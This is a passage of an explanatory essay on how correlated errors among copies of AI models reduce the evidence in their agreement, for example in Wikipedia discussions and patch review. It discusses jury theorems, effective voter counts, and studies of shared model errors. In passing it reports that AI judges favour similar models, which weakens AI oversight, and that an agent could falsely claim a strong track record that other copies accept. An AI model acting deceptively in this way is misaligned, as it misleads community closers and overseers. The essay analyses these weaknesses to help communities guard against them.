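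To produce that figure, the company would have to search its customers' conversations, and a very small number could expose someone. The company could instead publish the model's usual answer to the question, which would be less intrusive because it wouldn't involve reading any customer's conversation. Either way, the closer would depend on the company's honesty, which is a particular problem when the company has a stake in the decision, as it would in a standard on AI training.

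Contributors can declare their own use of models, and only they can say whether a model changed their mind. A declaration need not include a name or any official document, so contributors can remain mostly anonymous, although a detailed account of their habits might help others recognise them. Declarations are limited to what contributors choose to report.

Adler and colleagues draw on an economic argument that voluntary disclosure can work surprisingly well. If people can prove that their agents are trustworthy, they will, and everyone else's silence will look suspicious. The argument requires proof, though, and nobody can prove that they didn't ask a model for its opinion. A closer therefore can't infer much from silence, because someone who stays silent may have consulted a model or may never have used one.

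Closers could instead ask participants to say anonymously whether a model influenced their view, and which one. If fourteen of twenty supporters named the same model, the closer would know to check their shared reasons against other sources. The closer wouldn't know which fourteen, so nobody would lose influence by answering honestly.

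## How much evidence correlated votes carry

A closer who knows that several comments share a source still has to work out how much evidence their agreement gives about the right answer. This problem has an exact solution in simple cases. The simplest is a question with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a news site invented the interviews it published.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

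In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and one voter being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. Then, with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

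Adding two voters to a group changes the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the losing side. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a new pair corrects a wrong majority three times for every two times it overturns a right one, so each pair makes the majority slightly more accurate. If voters are right less than half the time, each added pair makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

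The theorem depends on votes being independent, a condition that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a common cause is enough to correlate people's votes, even if they don't influence each other. For example, jurors who never speak to each other may all believe the same lying witness. Similarly, if twenty editors separately consult the same model, the model is a common cause of their votes.

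Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. It sorts questions by everything the voters share, such as the evidence they have all seen. Each voter is more likely right than wrong on most questions, because the shared evidence helps, but more likely wrong on some, because it misleads. A very large group gets nearly all the helpful questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. As a group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the evidence helps, with questions on which it favours neither answer counting half. Under these assumptions, large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible.

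### The effective number of voters

The usual measure of a common cause's strength is the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 if voters' errors are independent and 1 if voters are always right or wrong together. Suppose each copy of a model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.9. If one copy gets a question wrong, another copy will also get it wrong 92% of the time, compared with 20% if the copies were independent.

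Reviewers can agree often even when their errors are uncorrelated. Two independent reviewers who are each right 95% of the time will give the same answer on about 90% of questions, because both are usually right. So a closer can't work out ρ from twenty commenters agreeing on one question. To estimate it, someone has to check whether the commenters' errors coincide on a set of questions with known answers.

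With ρ in hand, a short calculation gives the number of independent voters that a correlated group is worth. Score each of N voters 1 if right and 0 if wrong. One voter's score has variance *p*(1−*p*), and any two voters' scores have covariance ρ*p*(1−*p*). The average score is the sum of the N scores divided by N, so its variance is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

variance of the average = *p*(1−*p*) [1 + (N−1)ρ] / N

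For independent voters ρ is 0, and the variance is *p*(1−*p*)/N. The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated group. Setting the two variances equal gives:

effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

The variance of the total of twenty votes is the sum of 20 variances and 380 covariances, so the correlation between voters soon matters more than their individual variances. If twenty independent voters are each right 80% of the time, the share who are right has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between voters, it is 38 points, close to the 40 points for a single voter.

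| ρ | 20 voters count as | 1,000 voters count as | Most that any number can count as (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of voters never exceeds 1/ρ, so even with a weak correlation, extra voters eventually add almost no evidence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the example of a thousand voters at ρ = 0.1, who count as about ten. At that correlation, going from 20 voters to 1,000 adds only three effective voters.

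Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take the formula from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to correct for clustered samples. A pollster learns less about a country from twenty interviews in one village than from twenty in different places.

In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) splits the error of a model's copies into two parts. Some errors are random and differ between copies, so a vote tends to cancel them out. The others come from the shared weights, and every copy repeats them. Ferreira compares this to averaging readings from many voltmeters of the same factory model, which removes the noise but leaves the calibration error. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared errors.

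The same formula applies to people. If ρ among twelve editors is 0.1, they count as 5.7 independent voters. So discounting the copies' votes but counting every human vote in full would overstate the difference between the two groups. The difference is still large if ρ among the copies is near 0.9.

### Twelve people and twenty copies

The effective number is how many independent copies a group of copies is worth. A closer who has to combine the copies' votes with people's votes also needs to know how many people's votes one copy's vote is worth, which depends on how accurate the model is.

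Suppose twelve people and twenty copies of one model take part in the discussion about whether the news site invented interviews. Each person is right 60% of the time. The copies always agree, so ρ is 1, and they are right 80% of the time. Assume that the people's errors are independent of each other's and of the model's, that the two answers were equally likely before anyone commented, and that a coin toss settles ties. The closer only counts votes. This simplifies a Wikipedia closer's job a great deal, but it isolates what the votes contribute.

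| How the copies count | Group is right if the model is right 80% of the time | Group is right if the model is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% | 75% |
| As one vote | 81% | 74% |
| As 3.4 votes | 84% | 64% |
| As 20 votes | 80% | 40% |

Leaving out the good model wastes information, since it is more accurate than any of the people. But if each of the twenty copies gets a vote, they always outvote the twelve people, so the group loses the information in the people's votes. The group is then right exactly as often as the model, which is less often than if the copies shared one vote.

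A vote's best weight depends on how much it should change the closer's mind. Suppose the closer starts at even odds. A person's vote is 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong (60% against 40%), so it multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. The model's answer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Since 1.5 to the power of 3.4 is about 4, the model's answer should count as much as about 3.4 people's votes. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each voter's best weight is its log odds, log[*p*/(1−*p*)], where *p* is the voter's probability of being right.

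Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors than adding up log odds. The proof, which *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) outlines, pairs every possible pattern of right and wrong votes with its mirror image. The closer can't tell from the votes alone which pattern of the pair has occurred, so the best anyone can do is choose the more probable one, which this rule always does.

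In the example, the closer should side with the copies if the people split 6–6 or 7–5 against them, and with the people if the split is 8–4 or more against the copies. Any weight between two and four votes gives the same rule, so the closer doesn't need to get 3.4 exactly right. The copies should be able to overrule all twelve people only if the model is right more than 99.2% of the time.

The right-hand column shows the price of misjudging the model. If it is right only 40% of the time, counting all twenty copies drags the group down to 40%, while counting them once costs only about 2 points compared with leaving them out. (A closer who somehow knew that the model was this bad could do better still, at 77%, by counting its vote for the opposite answer.)

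A closer may not know whether the model is good or bad. Counting the copies as 3.4 votes instead of one gains about 3.5 points if the model is good and loses nearly 10 if it is bad, so the higher weight is better only if the closer is at least 73% confident that the model is good. Counting the copies as one vote is better than leaving them out as long as the closer is more than 25% confident. The rule "one operator, one voice" comes from concerns about fairness and deception, but in this example it is also a good choice for a closer who knows little about the model.

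Estimating the model's accuracy would require a record of its past answers. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) examines what happens when accuracy has to be estimated from such a record. Short records can be misleading. A model that is right 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten test questions right about 17% of the time, and so may appear to be at least 80% accurate. A model with a perfect record on ten questions would get infinite weight under the log-odds formula and so overrule everyone else.

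For sparse track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the amount by which a voter's observed accuracy exceeds one half. This rule gives the 80% model three times the weight of a 60% person, close enough to 3.4 to make no difference here. A voter with a perfect record gets the weight of five such people instead of infinitely many. But a group using this rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

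As far as anyone has reported, Wikipedia has no such records for models. They would be hard to compile because many disputes end without anyone learning the right answer. A model's accuracy on one kind of question, such as whether a quotation matches its source, may also be weak evidence of its accuracy on another, such as whether a news site is generally reliable.

The example also assumes, generously, that people's errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only "truly restrictive" assumption behind the log-odds weights. If the twelve people had all read the same misleading article about the site, a 10–2 split among them would be much weaker evidence than the formula assumes. If that article was also in the model's training data, the people and the copies could be wrong together, and weighing the two sides against each other wouldn't reveal the error.

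### When people defer to the model

Without the agents, only the twelve people vote. Eight of them judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. The other four ask the model and adopt its answer. The closer has no extra accounts to find and counts the twelve people as twelve votes.

With the good model, the group is right 82% of the time, up from 75% when everyone judged alone. With the bad model, it is right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Four people out of twelve can change the group's accuracy this much because the other eight are usually divided. If the four vote together, they are outvoted only when at least seven of the other eight vote against them.

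| People who defer to the model | Group is right with the good model | Group is right with the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% |
| 4 | 82% | 51% |
| 6 | 80% | 41% |
| 12 | 80% | 40% |

Even with the good model, the benefit peaks when three or four people defer. Four votes happen to be close to the model's best weight of 3.4. Each further person who defers pushes the model's weight further above that and removes an independent judgement. When six people defer, their choice can lose only if the other six all vote against it and the coin toss to break the tie also goes against it.

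Deferring to the model changes both people's accuracy and the correlation between their votes. These effects can be separated by replacing the four people who defer with four who are as accurate as the model but vote independently. If the independent voters were right 80% of the time, they would raise the group's accuracy to 88%. Correlation lowers it from there by 6 points, even though the model is good. If they were right 40% of the time, they would reduce the group's accuracy to 59%, and correlation reduces it by a further 8 points.

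The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes an older version of this situation, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Here the model is the opinion leader, and it can fill that role in many discussions at once.

A closer who knew which four had deferred could count their shared answer once. The group would then be right slightly less often with the good model (78% of the time) and much more often with the bad one (69%). Whether it is fair to count four people's votes as one is a separate question about representation. The closer can avoid that question by leaving the votes as they are and asking whether anyone has checked the model's answer. One editor who looks up the interviews and finds the people quoted in them could provide more evidence than all twelve votes.

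Discussion might also help, though not always. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that when people discuss a question, sharing their sources makes them more alike but also gives each person more evidence. If one of the eight links to the article that exposed the site, all twelve can take it into account. But if four people post the model's argument early and the others find it convincing, discussion spreads the model's error. A closer who sees twelve people agree at the end can't tell from the count which of these happened.

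### Where the effective number misleads

The effective number measures how much a group's average varies, so two groups with the same effective number can still differ in how often their majorities are right.

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and the same correlation among their copies, yet differ in how often a majority of copies is right. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time overall, with ρ about 0.14, so that no number of copies counts as more than about seven independent voters. Copies of Model A are right 95% of the time on half of all questions and 65% of the time on the other half. Copies of Model B are right 85% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 35% of the time on the tenth. A majority of seven independent voters who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 97% of the time. With a thousand copies of Model A, the majority will be right almost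 every time, because most copies are right even on the harder questions. With a thousand copies of Model B, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, because most copies are wrong on one question in ten.

Aksu proved the general rule that as a correlated group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the proportion of questions on which the average member is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, correlation slows the group's approach to certainty but doesn't prevent it. If there are some, adding members can't bring its error rate to zero. The most useful fact about a model for a closer is therefore which kinds of question most of its copies get wrong, and a single figure for ρ doesn't include this.

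McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model of correlation. If all the voters copy a single vote with probability 10% and otherwise vote independently, any two voters have a correlation of 0.1, so 1,001 of them count as about ten independent voters. McCaul measures how sharply the majority's verdict responds to a slight change in the evidence, and finds that this "gain" keeps growing with the square root of the group's size even after the effective number levels off. The majority is also more accurate than the effective number suggests. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for eleven independent voters, because nine times out of ten all 1,001 vote independently.

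These examples don't change the result for the twenty copies in the worked discussion. Those copies always agree, so their majority is right exactly as often as one copy. But the examples do mean that a closer shouldn't treat 1/ρ as a strict limit on what a large, loosely correlated group can know. Three hundred editors who sometimes all follow the same bad source may still be very reliable the rest of the time.

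Voting can also beat the prediction when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong votes may be split among them. Ferreira gave arithmetic problems to groups of up to 64 copies of a small language model. At the most random setting, each copy was right only 47% of the time, but the most common answer was right 63% of the time, since the copies that went wrong often gave different wrong answers. A calculation that distinguishes only right answers from wrong ones predicts that voting can't help such a group. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise note that a right answer can win the most votes even when each voter is right much less than half the time.

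This helps less in a request for comment, where people usually answer "support" or "oppose", so all the wrong votes go to the same option. It could help with a more open question, such as what year the news site changed owners. If 40% of voters give the right year and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong ones, the right year gets four times as many votes as any other. But if the model learned a wrong year in training, its copies' votes won't be spread out, and that year may win.

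These calculations apply only to questions with a right answer. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes the existence of a right answer as the controversial premise of all jury theorems, and adds that the answer must not depend on how the group deliberates or votes. The question of whether a protocol fails under heavy load has such an answer. The choice between two equally clear names for one of its settings may not. If no answer is right, nobody can be wrong, so there are no errors to correlate and ρ is undefined.

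The premise can hold for some questions about rules or values, because a standard that people created themselves is enough if it exists before the decision. For example, whether an edit follows a plainly worded Wikipedia guideline can have a right answer. But when closers count editors to learn how the community interprets an unclear guideline, the count itself helps settle the answer, so the effective number is the wrong thing to calculate.

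The request for comment about the news site mixes both kinds of question. Whether the site invented interviews is a matter of fact, while how much risk of error Wikipedia should accept in exchange for the site's coverage is at least partly for its editors to choose. A closer could first assess the evidence about the interviews and then ask the editors whether, given the answer, they still want to cite the site.

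## How alike copies of a model are in practice

The news site example assumed the worst case, in which twenty copies of a model always agree (ρ = 1). Researchers have measured the correlation on questions with known answers. It is usually somewhat below 1 for copies that can't read each other's answers, and very close to 1 for copies that discuss the question. Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model, but far more alike than independent voters.

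Many of these tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of those are smaller than the leading commercial models. The few results for recent commercial models show even more shared error.

### Copies of one model

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics, science and general knowledge. They ran teams of up to 30 copies, and in the first round no copy saw another's answer. The correlation between copies' correctness averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, depending on the model and task. At a correlation of 0.78, 30 copies are equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters.

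These copies had no influence on each other. On any one question, each copy's answer is a separate random draw from the same probabilities. The correlation appears across questions, because the model is almost sure to get some of them right and almost sure to get others wrong. If *p*ₖ is a copy's chance of answering question *k* correctly and *p̄* is the average of those chances, then:

ρ = (variance of *p*ₖ across questions) / [*p̄*(1−*p̄*)]

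Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall. If each copy's chance of being right is 70% on every question, the variance and ρ are both 0. If all the copies get the same 70% of questions right and miss the rest, ρ is 1.

In practice, copies of a model tend to miss the same questions. Going from two copies to thirty raised the accuracy of the team's most common answer by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Often some copies had the right answer but were outvoted. On one set of arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, while at least one of thirty copies was right 54% of the time.

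The average correlation of 0.78 may be too high for agents that think before they answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič told the models to answer first and explain afterwards, but two of the 13 reasoned first anyway. Copies of those two had an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.81 for the rest, and going from one copy to thirty improved accuracy by 7.2 points for one and 2.8 for the other. Making the sampling more random also lowered the correlation for one model, but the team's accuracy did not change because the copies gave a wider variety of wrong answers.

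Averaging numerical estimates from copies of a model also fails to remove most of the error, because the copies share it. On rough calculations, such as how much of something a city uses in a year, shared errors made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging even infinitely many copies could remove only the other 13%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that after the shared error on each question was subtracted, the copies' remaining errors had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, which is what separate random draws should produce.

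Asking a model the same question several times and distrusting any answer that changes will miss mistakes that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted an error as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking for disagreement between samples detected self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. If an operator runs twenty copies and they all give the same answer, that answer may be one of these errors.

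A second copy also has fewer errors to catch when the model is better. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), three copies of a model inferred what their teammates in cooperative tasks wanted or were going to do. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. So when one copy of the weaker model was wrong, the other two were also wrong half the time, compared with about 82% of the time for the stronger model. If the errors had been independent, all three copies of the stronger model would have been wrong together in about one case in 700. People showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Inferring a teammate's intentions is very different from checking a source, but the same arithmetic applies to any task where improvement first removes the errors that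 copies don't share.

### Different models

An operator who spreads agents over several companies' models gains less independence than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

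Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on more wrong answers. Accurate models also agreed on more of them, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared origins. Some pairs' wrong answers were almost identical for no apparent reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Someone closing a discussion could easily have counted these two models as separate sources.

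Part of this agreement comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who have never met would also tend to choose the same ones. This doesn't make the agreement better evidence that an answer is right, because tempting mistakes are the kind that several reviewers need to catch.

The 60% figure also isn't a value of ρ. It shows how often two models choose the *same wrong answer* once both are wrong, whereas ρ shows how far they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that combines the two. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

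similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option a little over 1% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.71. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full measure uses the probabilities that a model gives to every option, so it also distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.)

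Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers, but still found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Nine models also marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks, and a weaker link remained after controlling for the marked models' accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A closer who asked a model to grade the comments in a discussion could therefore overrate those drafted with a similar model, even if it was not the same one.

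Newer commercial models continue the trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference answers. The table gives the results for four groups on the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Group of judges | Average accuracy | Average ρ | Effective number of voters | Accuracy of the majority |
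|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three best AI judges tested by Hossain and colleagues came from three different companies, but they shared more of their errors than three Google models did. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation among the commercial models' errors hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how difficult each pair of responses was for the open-weight models.

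The panel in the bottom row has the most independent evidence, but its majority is not the most accurate because the weaker models' votes dilute those of the stronger ones. Other panels have done worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters on three sets of questions, and the panel never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points. In a real dispute, though, there is no answer key to show which member is best.

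An average correlation can also hide the questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models in a pool failed on about 3% of the questions, far more than their average pairwise correlation predicted. This figure rests on only 22 such questions in two tests, so the exact share is uncertain. These questions matter most to a community that hopes another company's model will catch a mistake, since no model in the pool would have helped.

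AI models seem to make more similar errors than people do, although the evidence is rough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. But that should affect people too, so it doesn't obviously explain a gap this large.

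Among the questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Colombian 87%, because it includes questions that the Llama model got right, whereas the 87% covers only questions that models missed. For example, if a second model misses 40% of the questions that the first one missed, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the first model's errors. The Llama model was also much larger, and its errors counted only if it repeated them in every sample. Asking another company's model is still a cheap and worthwhile check. If it disagrees, someone should look into the question, but its agreement gives the closer much weaker evidence than a second independent opinion would.

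### Copies that read each other's answers

In a request for comment or on a mailing list, later participants can read what earlier ones wrote. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues tested how this affects copies of a model. Three copies answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and answered again. As a control, three copies reconsidered the same question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's work. They ran the experiment on three open-weight models, each with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

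For two of the three models, a majority vote after three rounds of debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the copies' first answers. The third model's gain was too small to be sure of. Debating copies were unanimously wrong more often than copies that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Batra and colleagues ran some questions for twelve rounds. On questions with known answers where the copies had first disagreed, three debating copies ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reconsidered alone. Of the groups that started out divided, 94 to 99% were unanimous by the end if the copies debated, compared with about 36% if they reconsidered alone.

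Discussion can improve a group's answer and still make its agreement weaker evidence. For example, suppose three copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a question with two answers. The majority is right 65% of the time. All three agree on the right answer 22% of the time and on the wrong one 6% of the time, so when they agree without talking, they are right about 77% of the time.

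If the copies then discuss the question and the odd one out always gives in, the group still gives the majority's answer, which is right 65% of the time. But the group is now always unanimous, so it is unanimously wrong 35% of the time. If a lone copy with the right answer instead persuades the other two in a quarter of cases, and the odd one out otherwise gives in, discussion raises the group's accuracy to 72%, and the group is unanimously wrong the other 28% of the time. Its unanimity is still weaker evidence than agreement before talking, which was right 77% of the time, because the copies' separate judgements have already shaped the shared answer and can't also confirm it independently.

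The measured debates closely resembled the version in which the lone dissenting copy gives in. Of the groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous, 73 to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer.

Much of the improvement that people credit to debate may come from getting a second try. In their study of effective team size, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls in teams of up to 30 copies. In one control, each copy reread only its own earlier answer. In the other, it read "peer" answers taken from unrelated questions. On hard arithmetic, accuracy rose by 16.4 points with debate and by 18.2 points when each copy reconsidered alone. Reading the irrelevant answers helped about as much as reconsidering alone.

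Debate reduced the variety of answers. Thirty copies that reconsidered alone gave about as much variety on the arithmetic as six independent ones, while thirty that debated gave the equivalent of 1.8. On multiple-choice questions the figure for debate was about 1.2, but the copies had mostly agreed on those before debating. These figures measure variety rather than shared error, so a team that agrees because every copy is right also scores close to 1. Only mixing models from different companies raised the limits noticeably, to between 1.8 and 2.9.

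Copies often changed their answers before doing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues took copies that were about to change their answer and forced them to choose immediately after reading the others' messages. Depending on the model, 49 to 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 13 to 35% of copies that changed their answer while working alone. Many of the reasons a copy then writes for its new answer may elaborate a choice it has already made.

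The others' reasons generally swayed a copy more than their bare answers did, as a community would hope. A copy also gave more weight to a message described as coming from someone with a good track record, and the track record counted for more than being a professor. But the researchers had made up these descriptions and added them to the text. An agent in a real discussion could also falsely claim an excellent record on similar questions, and other copies might believe it without checking.

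A community that wants separate judgements from several copies would therefore have to collect them before any copy reads the thread. That is possible when one operator runs all the copies, but much harder when agents run by strangers join an open discussion over a week.

### When errors depend on the right answer

So far ρ has been a single number for all questions. In practice, models may share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, or the reverse. For example, a subtle bug can fool every copy of a model at once, while good patches might draw only a few unrelated objections. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) worked out how this difference affects rules such as "accept if at least four out of five approve".

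Suppose five copies of a model review patches. Each copy independently has an 80% chance of approving a good patch. Of the bad patches, 15% have a flaw the model can't detect, and all five copies approve those. Each copy has a 20% chance of approving each of the other bad patches.

| Approvals needed | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 94% | 20% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 74% | 16% |
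| All 5 | 33% | 15% |

Requiring unanimity here rejects more than half of the good patches that a threshold of four would accept, and it blocks almost no additional bad ones. The patches with the invisible flaw pass under every rule.

Unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a split vote. If good and bad patches are equally common, a patch with exactly four approvals is about 75 times as likely to be good as bad, because a patch with a flaw the model can't detect would have received all five. A patch with five approvals is only about twice as likely to be good as bad. Someone who wrongly assumed that the copies' errors were independent would think it was nearly 100 times as likely.

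Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 real models on whether to accept factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They already knew which of these were good and which were bad. They assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which is shared between voters, and estimated the correlation between these scores. This correlation is higher than ρ. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, a hidden-score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37.

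Repeated runs of one model had a median hidden-score correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs brought almost no benefit. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. At a correlation of 0.6, if each model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of models would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

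Those two averages are nearly equal, so a trap as strong as the one in the patch example is not typical, but it is possible and should be checked for. Individual pairs of models did differ between good and bad items. The researchers chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half. They calculated each committee's loss from how often it made each kind of mistake and how serious that kind was. The best thresholds cut this loss by 16% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the gain came from considering which mistake was more serious, and the rest came from allowing for correlated errors, which changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

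A project setting an approval threshold for a committee of agents should first compare the harm of accepting a security hole with the harm of delaying an improvement, and require more approvals if the security hole is much worse. But when the approvals come from copies of one model, raising the threshold past some point only delays good work. To catch the remaining flaws, the project needs a different kind of check, such as running the patch or showing it to a person who knows that part of the code.

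### What personas, instructions and documents change

An operator can easily make twenty copies look like a varied crowd by giving them different personas, but this only slightly reduces the correlation between their errors. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which describes a group of agents modelled on medical diagnosis, reports an error correlation of 0.690 for copies of one Qwen model with the same persona and 0.648 for copies with different personas. For a Gemma model, the figures were 0.667 and 0.644. At the Qwen figures, giving twenty copies different personas raises their effective number from 1.4 to 1.5.

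Giving copies different instructions for the same task doesn't make their judgments much more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked some judges to compare two responses directly and others to rate each one first, and on their main test the judges who shared a method were no more correlated than those who didn't. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for online shopping. Judges from the same family of models had a correlation of 0.53 and those from different families had 0.34, so a new model added more independence than a new prompt. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6 independent voters.

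Personas change how a model writes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with and without personas on the same open-ended tasks. With personas, the models gave deeper expert content and followed procedures more faithfully. But they also followed strict instructions 17 to 30 percentage points less often and added more unsupported specifics about the real world. For example, an agent told to write as a retired librarian might mention how its library used to catalogue the disputed news site. A closer could mistake this for first-hand knowledge, when the operator had only asked for a style.

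The effect of documents is less clear, because these experiments mostly varied personas, prompts and models. The debate results show that copies respond strongly to what they read, but text can also change their answers without giving them useful information. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies that read answers to unrelated questions gave more varied multiple-choice answers than copies that reread their own, but the teams were no more accurate. So twenty copies that have each read a different random web page may disagree more without having any new information about the news site.

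A relevant document, by contrast, can supply a fact that the model lacks, such as that the news site invented interviews. Once one copy has cited the article that exposed this, the other nineteen would add little by reading it, except to confirm that it says what the comment claims. If all twenty read the same misleading page, they share a new error.

### Disputes without an answer key

All these correlations depend on knowing the right answers, and mistakes in the answer key can distort them. When Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the reference answers for their estimation problems, 144 of the 529 looked implausible. One put the number of a person's ancestors at 2 followed by 90 zeros. Models that give sensible answers to such a question are all marked wrong, so they seem to share an error. Leaving these questions out lowered the average correlation between different models from 0.63 to 0.41.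 But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a check flagged only 5.5% of answers, and removing them changed little.

The problem is greater when the answer key records people's preferences. Hossain and colleagues also tested their judges on 300 pairs of responses that people had compared for safety. The three leading models matched the labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Some of these errors were probably real mistakes. In other cases, the models may have shared a reasonable view that the labellers did not hold. The correlation alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

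Many disputes in volunteer communities have no answer key, so ρ can't be calculated for them. Examples include whether an article should call a politician "controversial" and whether a protocol should be simpler or more flexible. Batra and colleagues also had no answer key for 700 of their 2,400 questions, which included moral dilemmas and questions of public policy. For those 700, they could measure how much copies changed each other's answers, but not whether the changes were improvements.

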